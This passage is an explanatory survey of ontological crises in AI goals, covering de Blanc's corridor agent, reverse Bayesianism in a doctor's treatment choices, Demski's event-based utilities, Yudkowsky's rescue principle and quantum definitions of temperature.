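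Someone could also ask the programmer, or watch the programmer's reactions. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) note that people rate what they believe a machine did, which may not be what it did. In one case they cite, people watching a video of a simulated robot hand gave it good ratings for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré propose to model what the person believes happened and treat the rating as a rating of that. They describe a person's ontology as a function that takes a course of events and returns the strength of each feature the person uses to think about it. A separate set of weights represents how much the person likes each feature. If a linear map converts the features in the machine's model into the person's features, and fits the person's beliefs about what they observe, the machine's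 model can express everything the person's ratings might mean.

Suppose the programmer also believes the corridor has four places, and praises the agent whenever it stands one step short of the right end. On this approach, the praise is credited to "the third place", because that is where the programmer thinks the agent is. The ratings then show only that the programmer likes old 3, which was already known. To choose between new 3 and new 4, the programmer has to learn about the fifth place and reconsider.

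### Colthurst's objection

Thomas Colthurst (2013), in *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*, raised a small objection to the method and a large one. The small one is that an agent should not have to construct φ, because the evidence that leads it to a new model will nearly always suggest a map as well. Special relativity, for example, ruled out relative velocities above the speed of light, but it also gave rules for combining the remaining velocities. This seems right for many changes in science. The corridor is an exception because the missing signal after three steps proves that there is an extra place but doesn't show which of the three middle places it is.

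A major objection is that U(φ(x)) may be the wrong utility function even when φ is right. Colthurst imagines a line with 10 positions, numbered 0 to 9, in which the utility of a position is its number. The agent then discovers that the line has 100 finer positions, numbered 0 to 99. The natural map divides by 10 and drops the remainder, so positions 70 to 79 all get utility 7 and position 80 gets 8. The agent wanted to reach the far end, but its translated utility rises only once every ten positions. If each step carries a penalty of 0.01 points, the agent will stop at position 90, because the last nine steps gain it nothing.

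Colthurst would rather have a smooth slope, such as x/10. To get one in general, the designer would give the agent *meta-preferences*, which rank possible utility functions before any particular goal comes in. They might favour functions that are simple, that respect the symmetries of the world, or that give similar values to states the agent can easily move between. The agent would then choose the highest-ranked function whose average over each group of new states equals the utility of the old state they came from. (Over positions 70 to 79, x/10 averages 7.45 and not 7, but subtracting 0.45 everywhere puts that right and changes no decision.)

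The only reply to the post pointed out that φ is probabilistic, so the new utility is an average, and it changes gradually from one position to the next if the probabilities do. De Blanc's matrix supports this. If the agent's utility in the old corridor is the number of the place, from 1 to 4, the five new places get 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4, whereas the blunter map would give 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, with a flat step. But the reply shows only that the translated goal need not jump. Colthurst chose the map that produced the staircase, and the reply doesn't work out what de Blanc's search would find for 10 positions and 100.

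Smoothing can also add preferences that the original goal did not contain. Suppose the goal is to stand at the right end and the agent uses the blunter map. New 3 and new 4 both count as old 3, so their utilities must average 0. A preference for smoothness then gives new 4 a positive value, because it is next to the right end, and gives new 3 an equally negative one. The agent would now rather be at the left end than in the middle, which the programmer never asked for. Colthurst accepts that mathematics can solve only part of the problem, and leaves the designer to supply good meta-preferences along with a good goal.

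### Where the method stops

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of hidden states, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large models. The corridor needs 40 numbers, 20 for each map. A household model with 20 objects, each in one of 10 positions, has 10²⁰ states, and each map would need a number for every pair of an old state and a new one. De Blanc leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and large models built from objects rather than a bare list of states.

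The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and the easy result for the right end depended on that. Suppose the agent replaced its three-signal sensor with one that measures the distance to the nearest wall. The old and new tables would have no signals in common, so the search could not compare them. Only the two actions, left and right, would still connect the models.

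De Blanc expected that in practice the programmer would write the goal for one simple model, and a program would translate it to a family of other models, such as corridors of every length, before anyone switched the agent on. The agent would then have a utility for every state in every model it could come to believe, but only if the true model belonged to the family. De Blanc also considered replacing the separate models with a single model that the agent would have from the start. This model would have utilities for only some of its states, and the agent would have to generalise from those to the rest.

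## A doctor who learns of a new outcome, and why this is not ordinary learning

The agent in the corridor needed a new model because its old one assigned zero probability to the signal it received. Most surprises are milder. Suppose a doctor believes that a new drug has a 0.6 chance of curing a patient and a 0.4 chance of leaving the patient as ill as before. An older drug cures half of all patients. With a utility of 1 for a cure and 0 for no cure, the new drug has an expected utility of 0.6 and the old one 0.5, so the doctor prescribes the new one.

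Then the doctor orders a blood test. Among patients whom the new drug would cure, 80% test positive, and among those it would fail to cure, 30% do. After a positive result, Bayes' rule gives

P(cure | positive) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

After a negative result, the chance of a cure with the new drug is 0.3, so the doctor switches to the old drug (assuming the result doesn't change the old drug's chance of a cure). The result can change the prescription, but a cure is still worth 1 and no cure is still worth 0.

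The doctor could have calculated both figures before the blood test. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), divide this kind of learning into two rules. The learner becomes certain of what was learned, and does not change any probability that was already conditional on it. The doctor already gave patients who test positive a 0.8 chance of cure, and the result shows that this patient is one of them.

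The two chances add up to 1 before and after any evidence, so updating in this way never leaves any probability for a third outcome.

### An outcome that was not on the list

Suppose that in some patients the drug clears up the original illness but causes a lifelong nerve disease that nobody has seen before. The doctor took "cure" to mean a return to health and "no cure" to mean that the original illness continues. This outcome is neither, so the doctor's model has to expand to include it.

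In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed that the old outcomes give up probability in proportion, so that the ratio between them stays the same. If the doctor puts the chance of the nerve disease at 0.10, the other 0.90 is split 3 to 2, as before, which gives 0.54 for a cure and 0.36 for no cure. The name fits because, if the doctor later learned that the drug could not cause the nerve disease, updating by Bayes' rule would bring back the original 0.6 and 0.4.

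Karni and Vierø derive the rule from the assumption that discovering a new outcome should not change which of two bets a person prefers if both pay the same when that outcome occurs. Before the discovery, the doctor is indifferent between a bet that pays 2 units of utility on a cure and one that pays 3 on no cure, since each has an expected utility of 1.2. If both bets pay nothing when the patient gets the nerve disease, the doctor must still be indifferent after the discovery. So 2 × P(cure) = 3 × P(no cure), and the ratio of P(cure) to P(no cure) is 3 to 2 however likely the nerve disease is.

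The rule does not determine the 0.10. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 would have kept the same ratio. Karni and Vierø accept this, and point out that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the starting probabilities either. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice. The doctor can also estimate the missing probability by following enough patients and counting how many have the new outcome.

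The doctor can't learn the missing utility by counting patients. Karni and Vierø's theorem preserves the old utilities because it assumes the doctor ranks gambles over the old outcomes as before. But it implies only that a doctor with consistent preferences will have some utility, u, for the nerve disease. The new drug is now worth 0.54 + 0.10u, which is more than the old drug's 0.5 if u is above −0.4. If the chance of nerve disease were 0.25, the new drug would be better only if u were above 0.2, which would make the nerve disease better than the original illness.

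A human doctor could probably come up with a value for u. The 1 and the 0 were shorthand for how well the patient's life would go, so the doctor can ask how much the nerve disease would disrupt it. A machine given only the two numbers would have no basis for choosing u.

### Putting a value on the unknown

The doctor might have assigned a utility to unknown outcomes before anyone knew about the nerve disease. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2014) add an outcome called "none of the above" to the list, with its own probability and utility. A low utility represents fear of the unknown, and a high one represents excitement.

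Suppose two doctors both give "none of the above" a probability of 0.10 for the new drug and 0 for the old one, which has been in use for decades. If that outcome has utility x, the new drug is worth 0.54 + 0.10x. The doctors agree about every probability, but one for whom x is −1 will prescribe the old drug, and one for whom x is 0 will prescribe the new one. Karni and Vierø explain how an observer could detect such an attitude toward an unknown outcome. Someone who prefers a bet on the new drug's success to a bet on the old drug's, but still chooses to take the old drug, is apparently worried about an outcome that neither bet covers.

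In the model, a gamble may have "none of the above" as its prize only in cases where something unforeseen does happen, because nobody can promise to deliver an outcome that nobody can describe. The utility of the unknown is a single number, x, which has to cover every possible surprise, from a metallic taste to sudden death. When doctors identify the nerve disease, the model doesn't require its utility to be x, or even close to x.

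The discovery may also change how likely the doctor thinks further surprises are. Suppose the doctor starts with 0.54 for a cure, 0.36 for no cure and 0.10 for "none of the above". A doctor who thinks the nerve disease was most of what there was to find might give it 0.07 and leave 0.03 for further surprises. Another might keep the full 0.10 for them. If that doctor gives the nerve disease 0.05, the chances of a cure and no cure fall to 0.51 and 0.34. The model allows both responses, and also allows a doctor to raise the chance of further surprises above 0.10.

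Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a "none of the above" that covers every other way the world might be. To subtract the known possibilities from the full set, the agent would need some grasp of the full set. They accept a more modest version, which stands for whatever the agent suspects it has left out.

### One kind of cure becomes two

In another version of the example, without the nerve disease, a long-term study follows the patients whom the new drug has cured. It finds that 80% of them sleep as they always did, while the other 20% sleep only four hours a night for the rest of their lives, without feeling tired. The doctor's single outcome "cure", which had a utility of 1, has split into two outcomes that need utilities u₁ (normal sleep) and u₂ (short sleep).

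An obvious requirement is that the new utilities should average out to the old one:

0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂ = 1

Colthurst put the same condition on the finer positions of his line. The condition keeps the value of the new drug at 0.6, so the drug does not become better or worse just because the doctor has noticed a distinction. But one equation cannot determine two unknowns. This one allows (1, 1), for a doctor who thinks sleep doesn't matter, (1.25, 0), which makes short sleep as bad as staying ill, and (0.75, 2), which makes the extra waking hours a great benefit.

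Suppose that an operation cures 55% of patients, all of whom sleep normally, and that half of those cured by the old drug become short sleepers.

| Treatment | Chance of cure with normal sleep | Chance of cure with short sleep | Value with (1, 1) | Value with (1.25, 0) | Value with (0.75, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Operation | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
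| Old drug | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The new drug is the best treatment under the first pair of utilities, the operation under the second, and the old drug under the third. All three pairs keep the new drug at 0.60 because the 0.8 and 0.2 in the averaging condition came from that drug's patients.

The doctor could insist that the old drug keep its old value too. That would require 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ = 1, and (1, 1) is the only pair that satisfies both equations. So if treatments differ in the mix of cures they produce, a doctor who refuses to revalue any of them must conclude that sleep doesn't matter. A machine with this policy could never assign different values to outcomes that its designers had failed to distinguish.

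Karni and Vierø also consider refinement, but their kind doesn't cause this problem. In their model, each state specifies what every available treatment would do. When somebody invents the operation, the state "the drug would cure this patient" splits into one state where the operation would work too and one where it wouldn't. The possible consequences are still a cure and no cure, so the doctor needs no new utilities. The sleep study does cause the problem, because it splits something that the goal assigns a value to.

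### Whether the old value should survive

The averaging condition assumes that 1 was the right value for the mixture of cures. But the doctor who chose that number was probably picturing a patient who sleeps normally. In that case u₁ is 1, and if u₂ is 0.5, the average value of a cure is 0.9.

This lower average makes no difference if the doctor is only choosing between ways to cure the patient. The utility of no cure is fixed at 0, so dividing both utilities by 0.9 would restore the average to 1 without changing the ranking of the treatments. The lower average matters when the doctor has to weigh a cure against something else. Suppose the doctor subtracts 0.55 because the new drug is very unpleasant to take, and the patient has no other treatment available. If a cure is worth 1, the drug is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.55 = 0.05, and the patient should take it. If a cure is worth 0.9, the drug is worth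 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.55 = −0.01, and the patient is better off without it.

Philosophers have mostly debated whether beliefs should survive a discovery of this kind, and have said less about values. Richard Bradley, whom Steele and Stefánsson quote, defended keeping the old ratios on the conservative principle that a discovery should change only the attitudes it bears on. Steele and Stefánsson reply that merely thinking of a new possibility can bear on the old ones. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house when your partner was supposed to be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests a possibility you hadn't thought of, that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. An affair now seems less likely, compared with an innocent friendship, than it did before.

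Steele and Stefánsson also give an example of refinement. You know that the local cinema is showing a foreign film, which may be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the language might be easy or difficult to follow. You know the owner has simple tastes, so you expect easy language, and because you associate easy language with thrillers, you now think a thriller more likely than before. They conclude that the ratio of two possibilities' probabilities should stay the same only when the discovery is not evidence about those possibilities.

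A defender of the rule could say that in these examples the agent first adds the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then changes those ratios through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, since nothing happens between the two steps to prompt the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, distinguishes two different stages. The agent first revises what it is able to think about, and then extends its beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that nobody can properly state a rule for the second stage without a theory of the first.

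Steele and Stefánsson mostly take an agent's basic values as given. But they say planners should hope that later discoveries won't change the values they assign to broad outcomes, which implies that those values might change. They also argue that people should not expect their preferences to change in a particular direction just because they will become aware of more possibilities, except when an experience changes their fundamental values. If you now want to go to the beach, but predict that you would rather stay at home once you had thought of everything, you should already prefer to stay at home. Otherwise you would be willing to pay to stop your better-informed self from choosing. By this argument, a doctor who expects long-term studies to make cures look worse should lower the value of a cure before the studies come out, though a doctor who had no such expectation may still be right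 to lower it afterwards.

The averaging condition is attractive for a machine because it requires no judgement about sleep. It works well if the designers would still have written down 1 after reading the study, but if they would have written 0.9, the machine keeps the wrong value.

### When old outcomes drop out

Some discoveries remove old possibilities as well as adding new ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, give the example of an injured athlete considering a painkiller. The athlete expects to be out until next year without the drug, but to have an even chance of competing next month after taking it. The athlete then learns that the drug is highly addictive. Anyone who takes it will need rehabilitation, so they can't compete next month and may never compete again.

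In this extended theory, the ratio rule applies only to states that were possible both before and after the discovery. The athlete started with two possible states, and only one is still possible (competing next year with or without the drug), so there is no ratio to preserve. But "next month" and "next year" still mean what they did before, and their utilities carry over.

Replacement can even remove the old outcome entirely. For a doctor trained in the ancient theory of humours, a cure restored the balance of blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Modern physiology has no such balance. A doctor whose goal was to restore it has no surviving outcome whose utility they could keep, and cannot split the old outcome into finer ones and average over them.

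### A hypothesis space with room for everything

Perhaps the doctor's mistake was to begin with too short a list. If an agent's hypothesis space contained every possibility from the start, as AIXI's contains every program, all its learning would be ordinary updating.

De Canson defends this position for beliefs in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that orthodox Bayesian theory can treat every growth in awareness as a refinement, in which a person learns to tell apart possibilities they had lumped together. On this view, "none of the above" was already on the doctor's list, and the doctor can now distinguish the nerve disease from the other possibilities it covered.

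That may settle the probabilities, but the doctor must then value two kinds of cure instead of the nerve disease. Suppose "none of the above" had a utility of −0.4 and now splits into two equally likely parts, the nerve disease (with utility u₁) and whatever is still unknown (u₂). The averaging condition requires 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ = −0.4. The pairs (−0.4, −0.4), (−1, 0.2) and (1, −1.8) all satisfy it, so the nerve disease might be worse than the original illness or as good as a full recovery.

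A large hypothesis space may also leave out the truth. *Realizability* is the assumption that the agent initially gives a probability above zero to the environment that produces its observations. Bayesian agents can predict fairly well without this assumption. Loss can be measured in bits, with a predictor losing one bit each time it gives a probability of 1/2 to what then happens. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1,000, the agent's total loss will exceed that hypothesis's by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however many predictions it makes. This holds even if every hypothesis is false, so the agent does nearly as well as the best of them.

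However, MIRI lists several other things that can go wrong: beliefs may swing back and forth forever, stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies, and estimates of hidden variables and causes may be badly off. Suppose the new drug actually cures 50% of patients, but the doctor considers only the hypotheses that it cures 40% and that it cures 60%. Each cure multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After 100 patients, ten more cures than failures would not be unusual, and would give odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of 60%. A later run of failures would make the doctor just as confident of 40%, and the doctor would keep switching between the two hypotheses as long as new patients were treated.

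Hidden variables are the most worrying item on MIRI's list for an agent with a goal. The doctor wants the patient to be healthy, and infers the patient's health from tests and symptoms. An agent can predict the test results very well and still be wrong about the condition that produces them, which is what its goal refers to. MIRI adds that the known proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicts well, all assume realizability, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include an exact model of the world. An agent that is part of the world it models can't generally rely on that assumption, because such a model would have to include an exact model of the agent.

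One could also argue that the problem goes away because an agent whose beliefs and goal share one vocabulary will never abandon that vocabulary, which was one objection to Armstrong's five severities. Whatever the agent observes, it either becomes more and more confused or finds an explanation in its original terms, and its utility function still applies in both cases.

Imagine a hospital machine that can describe patients only as cured or still ill. Patients with the nerve disease no longer have the original illness, so "cured" is the description that better explains their test results. The machine concludes that the new drug cures 64% of patients. It has a utility for every state it can describe, so it detects no crisis.

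If the hospital's designers would give the nerve disease a utility of −5, the new drug is worth 0.54 − 0.50 = 0.04 to them, far less than the old drug's 0.5. But the machine values the new drug at 0.64 and keeps prescribing it. Its goal is well defined, like that of the diamond machine whose model contained only classical atoms, but it no longer matches what the designers meant by a cure.

A richer vocabulary for its beliefs would let the machine represent the nerve disease. But then someone would have to say what counts as a cure under every hypothesis the machine might come to believe, including ones no doctor has thought of. If they did this before switching the machine on, they would be choosing the utilities when they knew least about the outcomes.

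### Preferences over events

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, thinks the usual theory assigns utilities to the wrong things. It often assumes that a rational agent has a utility for every complete physical configuration of the universe. Under that assumption, someone who cares about health needs a rule for identifying health in an arrangement of particles, and a new rule whenever physical theory changes.

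Demski suggests starting from *events*, such as "the patient is cured" or "it rains tomorrow", and assigning probabilities and utilities to them directly. He takes this approach from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The theory doesn't need to include complete worlds, since it may always be possible to describe an event in more detail. Tables and chairs have the same standing as quarks, because the agent infers all of them from experience.

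The averaging condition is part of the framework. For the doctor, it says

U(cure) = P(normal sleep | cure) × U(cure with normal sleep) + P(short sleep | cure) × U(cure with short sleep)

In the usual theory, the doctor would derive the left side from the right. Here the doctor can start from either side, as long as the two are consistent. The doctor can assign a utility to "cure" alone, and work out the finer utilities if the distinction comes up.

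Ordinary evidence can therefore change the utility of an event. Suppose the doctor's utilities are (1.25, 0), and a larger study finds that half of all cured patients become short sleepers. The utility of a cure then falls from 1 to 0.625, although the doctor has not thought of any new outcome. The blood test left the utility of a cure unchanged only because it provided no evidence about which kind of cure the patient would have.

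Demski's second reason for preferring events concerns what an agent can compute. Suppose the utility is 10 if someone eventually presses a button and −10 if nobody ever does. No program can calculate this utility by reading an endless record of days, because however long the button has gone unpressed, someone may press it tomorrow. An agent that works with events needs only a probability that someone will ever press it, which it can revise each day.

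Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, was not persuaded, and pointed out in a review of the post that the probability may be impossible to compute too. If someone presses the button when a randomly chosen computer program stops, and never presses it if the program runs forever, then the probability of a press is a number that mathematicians have proved uncomputable.

Kosoy agrees that a change of ontology is a real problem for utilities over physical worlds, but calls the proposal "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, explain how observations change the utilities of those propositions, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Kosoy also doesn't think agents need to give up utility functions, and points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps them but replaces ordinary expected values with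 a different kind. Kosoy acknowledges that this theory has its own drawbacks.

The doctor's case supports the charge that the framework is missing something. The pairs (1, 1), (1.25, 0) and (0.75, 2) all satisfy the condition on U(cure), so the condition still doesn't determine which treatment to choose. The problem is worse for the doctor who believed in humours, who can give a utility to the event "the humours are in balance" but has no rule in the framework for transferring it to any event in modern physiology.

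## Valuing warmth after heat turns out to be moving particles

Nothing in modern physiology corresponds to the balance of the humours, but heat is still part of modern physics. Hot water is still hot now that people know it consists of moving molecules. Whether this discovery creates a crisis for an agent that values heat depends on how the agent's goal defines heat.

De Blanc's agent, which has to keep a region of space at a given temperature, might find no atoms in its quantum model. Its formula for temperature can go wrong even if the new model still contains atoms, so that the agent can find everything the formula refers to.

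### Temperature as energy

Imagine that the region contains a solid in which each atom vibrates around a fixed place, along a single line. In classical physics, the mean energy of such an atom is

E = kT

where T is the temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Half of this is energy of motion and half is stored in the bonds, as in a stretched spring. The programmer can therefore define the temperature as E/k, and tell the agent to keep it at 300, which is a warm room (27 °C).

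In quantum theory, an atom that vibrates at frequency f can only have the energies hf/2, 3hf/2, 5hf/2 and so on, where h is Planck's constant. The derivation in Oregon State University's *Lecture* (2020) on thermal radiation averages over these levels, with less weight on the higher ones, and arrives at

E = hf × (1/2 + 1/(exp(hf/kT) − 1))

The second term in the brackets is the average number of steps the atom is above its lowest level. When kT is much larger than hf, this number is close to kT/hf − 1/2. The halves cancel, so E is close to kT again. When kT is much smaller than hf, the atom is almost always at its lowest level, where it still has an energy of hf/2.

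Suppose the bonds are stiff enough to vibrate about 31 trillion times a second, so that hf/k is 1,500 K. At 300 K, hf is then 5kT, and E/k is 5 × (0.5 + 0.0068) × 300, or about 760 K, which is about 2.5 times the true temperature.

| True temperature (K) | E/k (K) | E/k after subtracting the lowest-level energy (K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0 |
| 300 | 760 | 10 |
| 600 | 884 | 134 |
| 1,500 | 1,623 | 873 |
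| 3,000 | 3,062 | 2,312 |

True temperature here is the quantity that two bodies have in common when no heat flows between them. A thermometer works because it settles at the same temperature as whatever it touches. In the classical model, true temperature and E/k were always equal, so the programmer had no reason to say which one the goal was about.

The choice now matters a great deal, though it would not have affected the agent's behavior in a classical world. An agent that tries to get E/k as close as possible to 300 will cool the region towards absolute zero, because even there E/k is 750. An agent that makes the seemingly sensible correction of subtracting the energy that the atoms can never lose will heat the region to 564 °C, because the corrected figure reaches 300 only at a true temperature of 837 K. Only an agent that defines temperature by the flow of heat will keep the region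 warm.

E/k can also give the wrong direction for heat flow. At a true temperature of 400 K, a softer solid whose atoms vibrate a tenth as fast has an E/k of about 405. If it touches the stiff solid at 300 K, heat flows from the soft solid to the stiff one, even though the stiff one has a much higher E/k.

### Ice that counts as warmer than water

The same thing happens in a glass of water. Ramírez and Herrero (2011), in *Kinetic energy of protons in ice Ih and water*, explain that the mean kinetic energy of an atomic nucleus depends only on temperature in classical physics, but in quantum theory it also depends on the forces around the nucleus, since a particle confined to a small space cannot be at rest. Widom, Swain and colleagues (2010), in *Thermodynamic Evidence for Water as a Quantum Mechanical Liquid*, applied the classical formula to the measured kinetic energy of hydrogen nuclei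 in water at about 300 K and got a "temperature" of roughly 1,100 K, about 3.7 times too high.

Cooling the water can raise this figure. Andreani, Romanelli and Senesi (2016), in *Direct measurements of quantum kinetic energy tensor in stable and metastable water*, fired neutrons at water and ice and used the scattering to work out the mean kinetic energy of the hydrogen nuclei. It was 146 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) in water at 300 K, 156 meV in water kept liquid at 271 K, and 157 meV in ice at 271 K. The classical formula converts these energies to about 1,130 K for the room-temperature water and about 1,215 K for the ice, so an agent that measured warmth this way would freeze a pond in order to warm it.

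These measurements are difficult, and an earlier experiment gave a figure of 228 meV for liquid water at 271 K. Simulations by Ramírez and Herrero give values for water and ice at 270 K that are about 8 meV lower than those Andreani and colleagues measured. But the simulations also give hydrogen slightly more kinetic energy in ice than in liquid water at the same temperature, so the two definitions would disagree even if the newer measurements needed correcting.

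The agent now knows all the relevant physics but still has to find out which definition of warmth it cared about. If the programmer wanted to keep seedlings alive, the agent should use the flow of heat, which determines whether they freeze. A physicist studying the motion of hydrogen might have meant kinetic energy.

Even without a record of the purpose, there is some reason to prefer the ordinary temperature. Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas in equilibrium as a main example of a concept that meets their condition for translation, since any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of it. They suggest that scientists could use the condition to check whether a concept is likely to survive into future theories.

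E/k does less well on this test. In a tank of ice and water at the same temperature, an observer can't work out E/k for the water from a piece of the ice without also knowing how tightly each substance holds its atoms. However, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies only where the old and new models make the same predictions. Classical and quantum physics nearly do so for a thin, warm gas, but not for a stiff solid. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent can find the temperature in its new model, and the programmer may have cared about something else.

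### The rescue principle

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that when X turns out to consist of Y, an agent should value Y as it valued X unless it has a particular reason not to.

Yudkowsky imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake. Its members want the world around them to be warm, not just to feel warm, in the way that people want their friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Then scientists prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and picturing bouncing particles gives nobody a warm feeling. Some members despair, concluding that the universe contains no heat and that their sense of warmth was always an illusion. Others conclude that this motion is heat, and that the bathwater contains as much of it as before. They still want it, and they make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine fast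 particles. Yudkowsky calls this second response rescuing the utility function.

The argument for it begins by explaining the despair. People's emotions respond to the picture of the world they were born with, in which warmth is a simple quality, and don't automatically respond to one learned from physics. People would therefore feel nothing about the particles whether or not the particles were heat, so the lack of feeling isn't evidence that heat doesn't exist.

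Yudkowsky then separates two claims that "there is no such thing as heat" combines. The first, that heat is not a basic ingredient of physics, is a fact about the universe. The second, that only basic ingredients are worth valuing, is a judgement that no experiment could establish. Yudkowsky finds this judgement strange because people had no reason to expect the lowest level of the universe to match the picture in their heads, and anyone who insists on a match will almost certainly be disappointed.

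Heat is a convenient example because it is fairly easy to see how moving particles could melt an ice cube, or how their motion could spread from a hot object to a cold one. The cases Yudkowsky has in mind are harder to picture, such as whether happiness still matters if it consists of neurons firing. If people couldn't see the connection, telling themselves to value the neurons might feel like self-deception. Yudkowsky thinks the argument still applies, because how easily people can picture a connection doesn't affect whether it exists.

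There are two rough ways to check a rescue. First, it should leave everyday preferences mostly unchanged, so someone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter still does. Second, the result should resemble what people would have taken for granted if they had grown up knowing the physics.

The first check matters for heat itself. Yudkowsky describes heat as "disordered kinetic energy", and an agent that took this literally would consider a frozen pond warmer than a summer one. Subtracting the motion an atom has at absolute zero, on the grounds that it isn't disordered, gives the last column of the table, which is no better. A person who valued warmth would see that the ponds were ranked wrongly and look for a better account of heat. De Blanc's agent can't do this, because its programmer gave it a formula and no judgements about which pond is warmer. The rescue seems to need such judgements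 to check the result against, and a utility function alone doesn't contain them.

A commenter on the page proposed instead that heat as people experience it is the basic thing, and that moving particles are only a model of it. The commenter found it odd that scientific models keep changing while the built-in picture of heat stays the same. Treating the experience as basic would protect the goal from new physics, but it seems to change what the goal is about. Yudkowsky's species wanted warm surroundings, and if only the experience counts, a drug that made everyone feel warm in a blizzard would satisfy the goal just as well. Goals defined over an agent's own inputs have the same weakness.

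### Why consistency does not settle it

Arbital presents the principle as a norm, and doesn't claim to prove it. To explain why a proof is unlikely, Yudkowsky compares three kinds of agent:

- A confused agent has feelings about warmth and a theory about particles, doesn't know how they fit together, and wants to resolve the tension.
- An indifferent agent has erased all its feelings about warmth. It doesn't value warmth, and doesn't want to value it.
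- A rescued agent feels about the motion of particles as people ordinarily feel about warmth, and wants to go on doing so.

The indifferent agent and the rescued agent are both consistent, so the confused agent can't decide which to become just by trying to be consistent. (The case of people who exist now raises more sharply the question of whether there is a correct choice when several are consistent.) Arguments for valuing heat won't persuade the indifferent agent, just as arguments for valuing paperclips wouldn't persuade a human, and arguments for ceasing to value heat won't persuade the rescued agent.

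Yudkowsky therefore addresses his argument to the confused agent, which in practice means a human being. The argument relies on the intuition that ending up with a utility function that is zero everywhere isn't sensible. Yudkowsky accepts this, but points out that someone who has not yet settled on any principles has nothing firmer to reason from.

Someone who decides that indifference is the ideal may also reconsider later, because humans can't rewrite their own minds and the old feelings remain. A machine that could edit its own goals might erase the only thing that would have led it to reconsider.

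Many machines would never be confused. The coin robot whose counter returns 0 everywhere is already indifferent to coins, and has no remaining attachment to them that an argument could appeal to. Its designer would have had to build in the rescue beforehand. But a programmer can't yet implement "value Y as you valued X", because the instruction doesn't include a way to find Y. Arbital's page on ontology identification calls this step utility rebinding, and describes finding a formula for it as an open problem.

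### The heat of chili and the heat of a fire

Yudkowsky considers a harder version, in which the species has always thought of the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable warmth, and then learns that they are physically different.

By default, both things inherit the old value, and the species now has two kinds of warmth to care about. But if the discovery also changes how its members feel about chili, they need a more complicated rescue, and it is no longer obvious which physical things should inherit the value of warmth.

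Suppose a household gives 10 points to a lit fire and 10 to a pot of chili, both for their warmth. Effort subtracts 6 points for lighting the fire and 2 for cooking the chili. On a freezing night with time for only one, the chili scores higher under the old goal, by 8 points to 4. It still does if both kinds of heat keep their old value. If only the fire's heat keeps it, the chili scores −2 and the household lights the fire.

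The default preserves the old choices, including those that depended on the confusion. That is reasonable if the household liked chili and fires equally for their own sake, but a mistake if chili got its 10 points only because everyone assumed it warmed the house. We can't tell from the old number which was true, as with the doctor's two kinds of cure.

### Values attached to larger things

People seem to handle the simpler kind of discovery without much trouble. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the same reason as MIRI, which is that people's values are about high-level things rather than atoms.

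An example from Arbital fits this explanation. Alice believes in private property, but then worries because property consists of atoms, and even her body constantly exchanges gases with an atmosphere that belongs to everyone. She could give up on ownership, or decide that she owns whatever atoms are in her body and belongings at the time. But her belief in property never depended on a false theory of matter, so she can keep all of it. She owns her bicycle rather than a particular set of atoms, so it remains hers as the tyres wear down.

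The temperature agent could work in a similar way. Let x be a complete description of the atoms in the region, and let g be a rule that works out from x how warm the region is. The agent's utility is then

V(x) = U(g(x))

where U is defined only over degrees of warmth. When physics changes, the agent needs a new x and a new g, but U can stay as it was. The important question is whether g belongs to the agent's goal or to its beliefs. De Blanc's programmer made g = E/k part of the goal, so no evidence can correct it. If g were a belief about how atoms produce warmth, the agent would notice that E/k fails to predict thermometers, melting ice and the flow of heat, and it would look for a rule that does better.

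A commenter on Arbital's page argued that an AI that adopts a new physical theory could relearn what a word refers to by the same process it used the first time, or that its beliefs about the word might shift along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter suspected that the whole problem came from toy examples with hand-written definitions. The best-known of these is the diamond-making agent, which Arbital compares to a person who sees no room for love in a universe of atoms.

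This answer seems right about temperature, because thermometers and ice provide so much evidence about which rule is correct. It is less convincing about chili, because further experiments could show exactly how a pepper differs from a fire, but not whether the household should count both as warmth.

It is also unclear how a machine would coordinate models at different levels of detail. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when choosing an alloy, and moves easily between the two. According to Demski and Garrabrant, standard probability theory has no good account of how to move between levels like this. An agent with limited computing power has to rely mostly on its cruder models and decide when to switch to a more accurate one.

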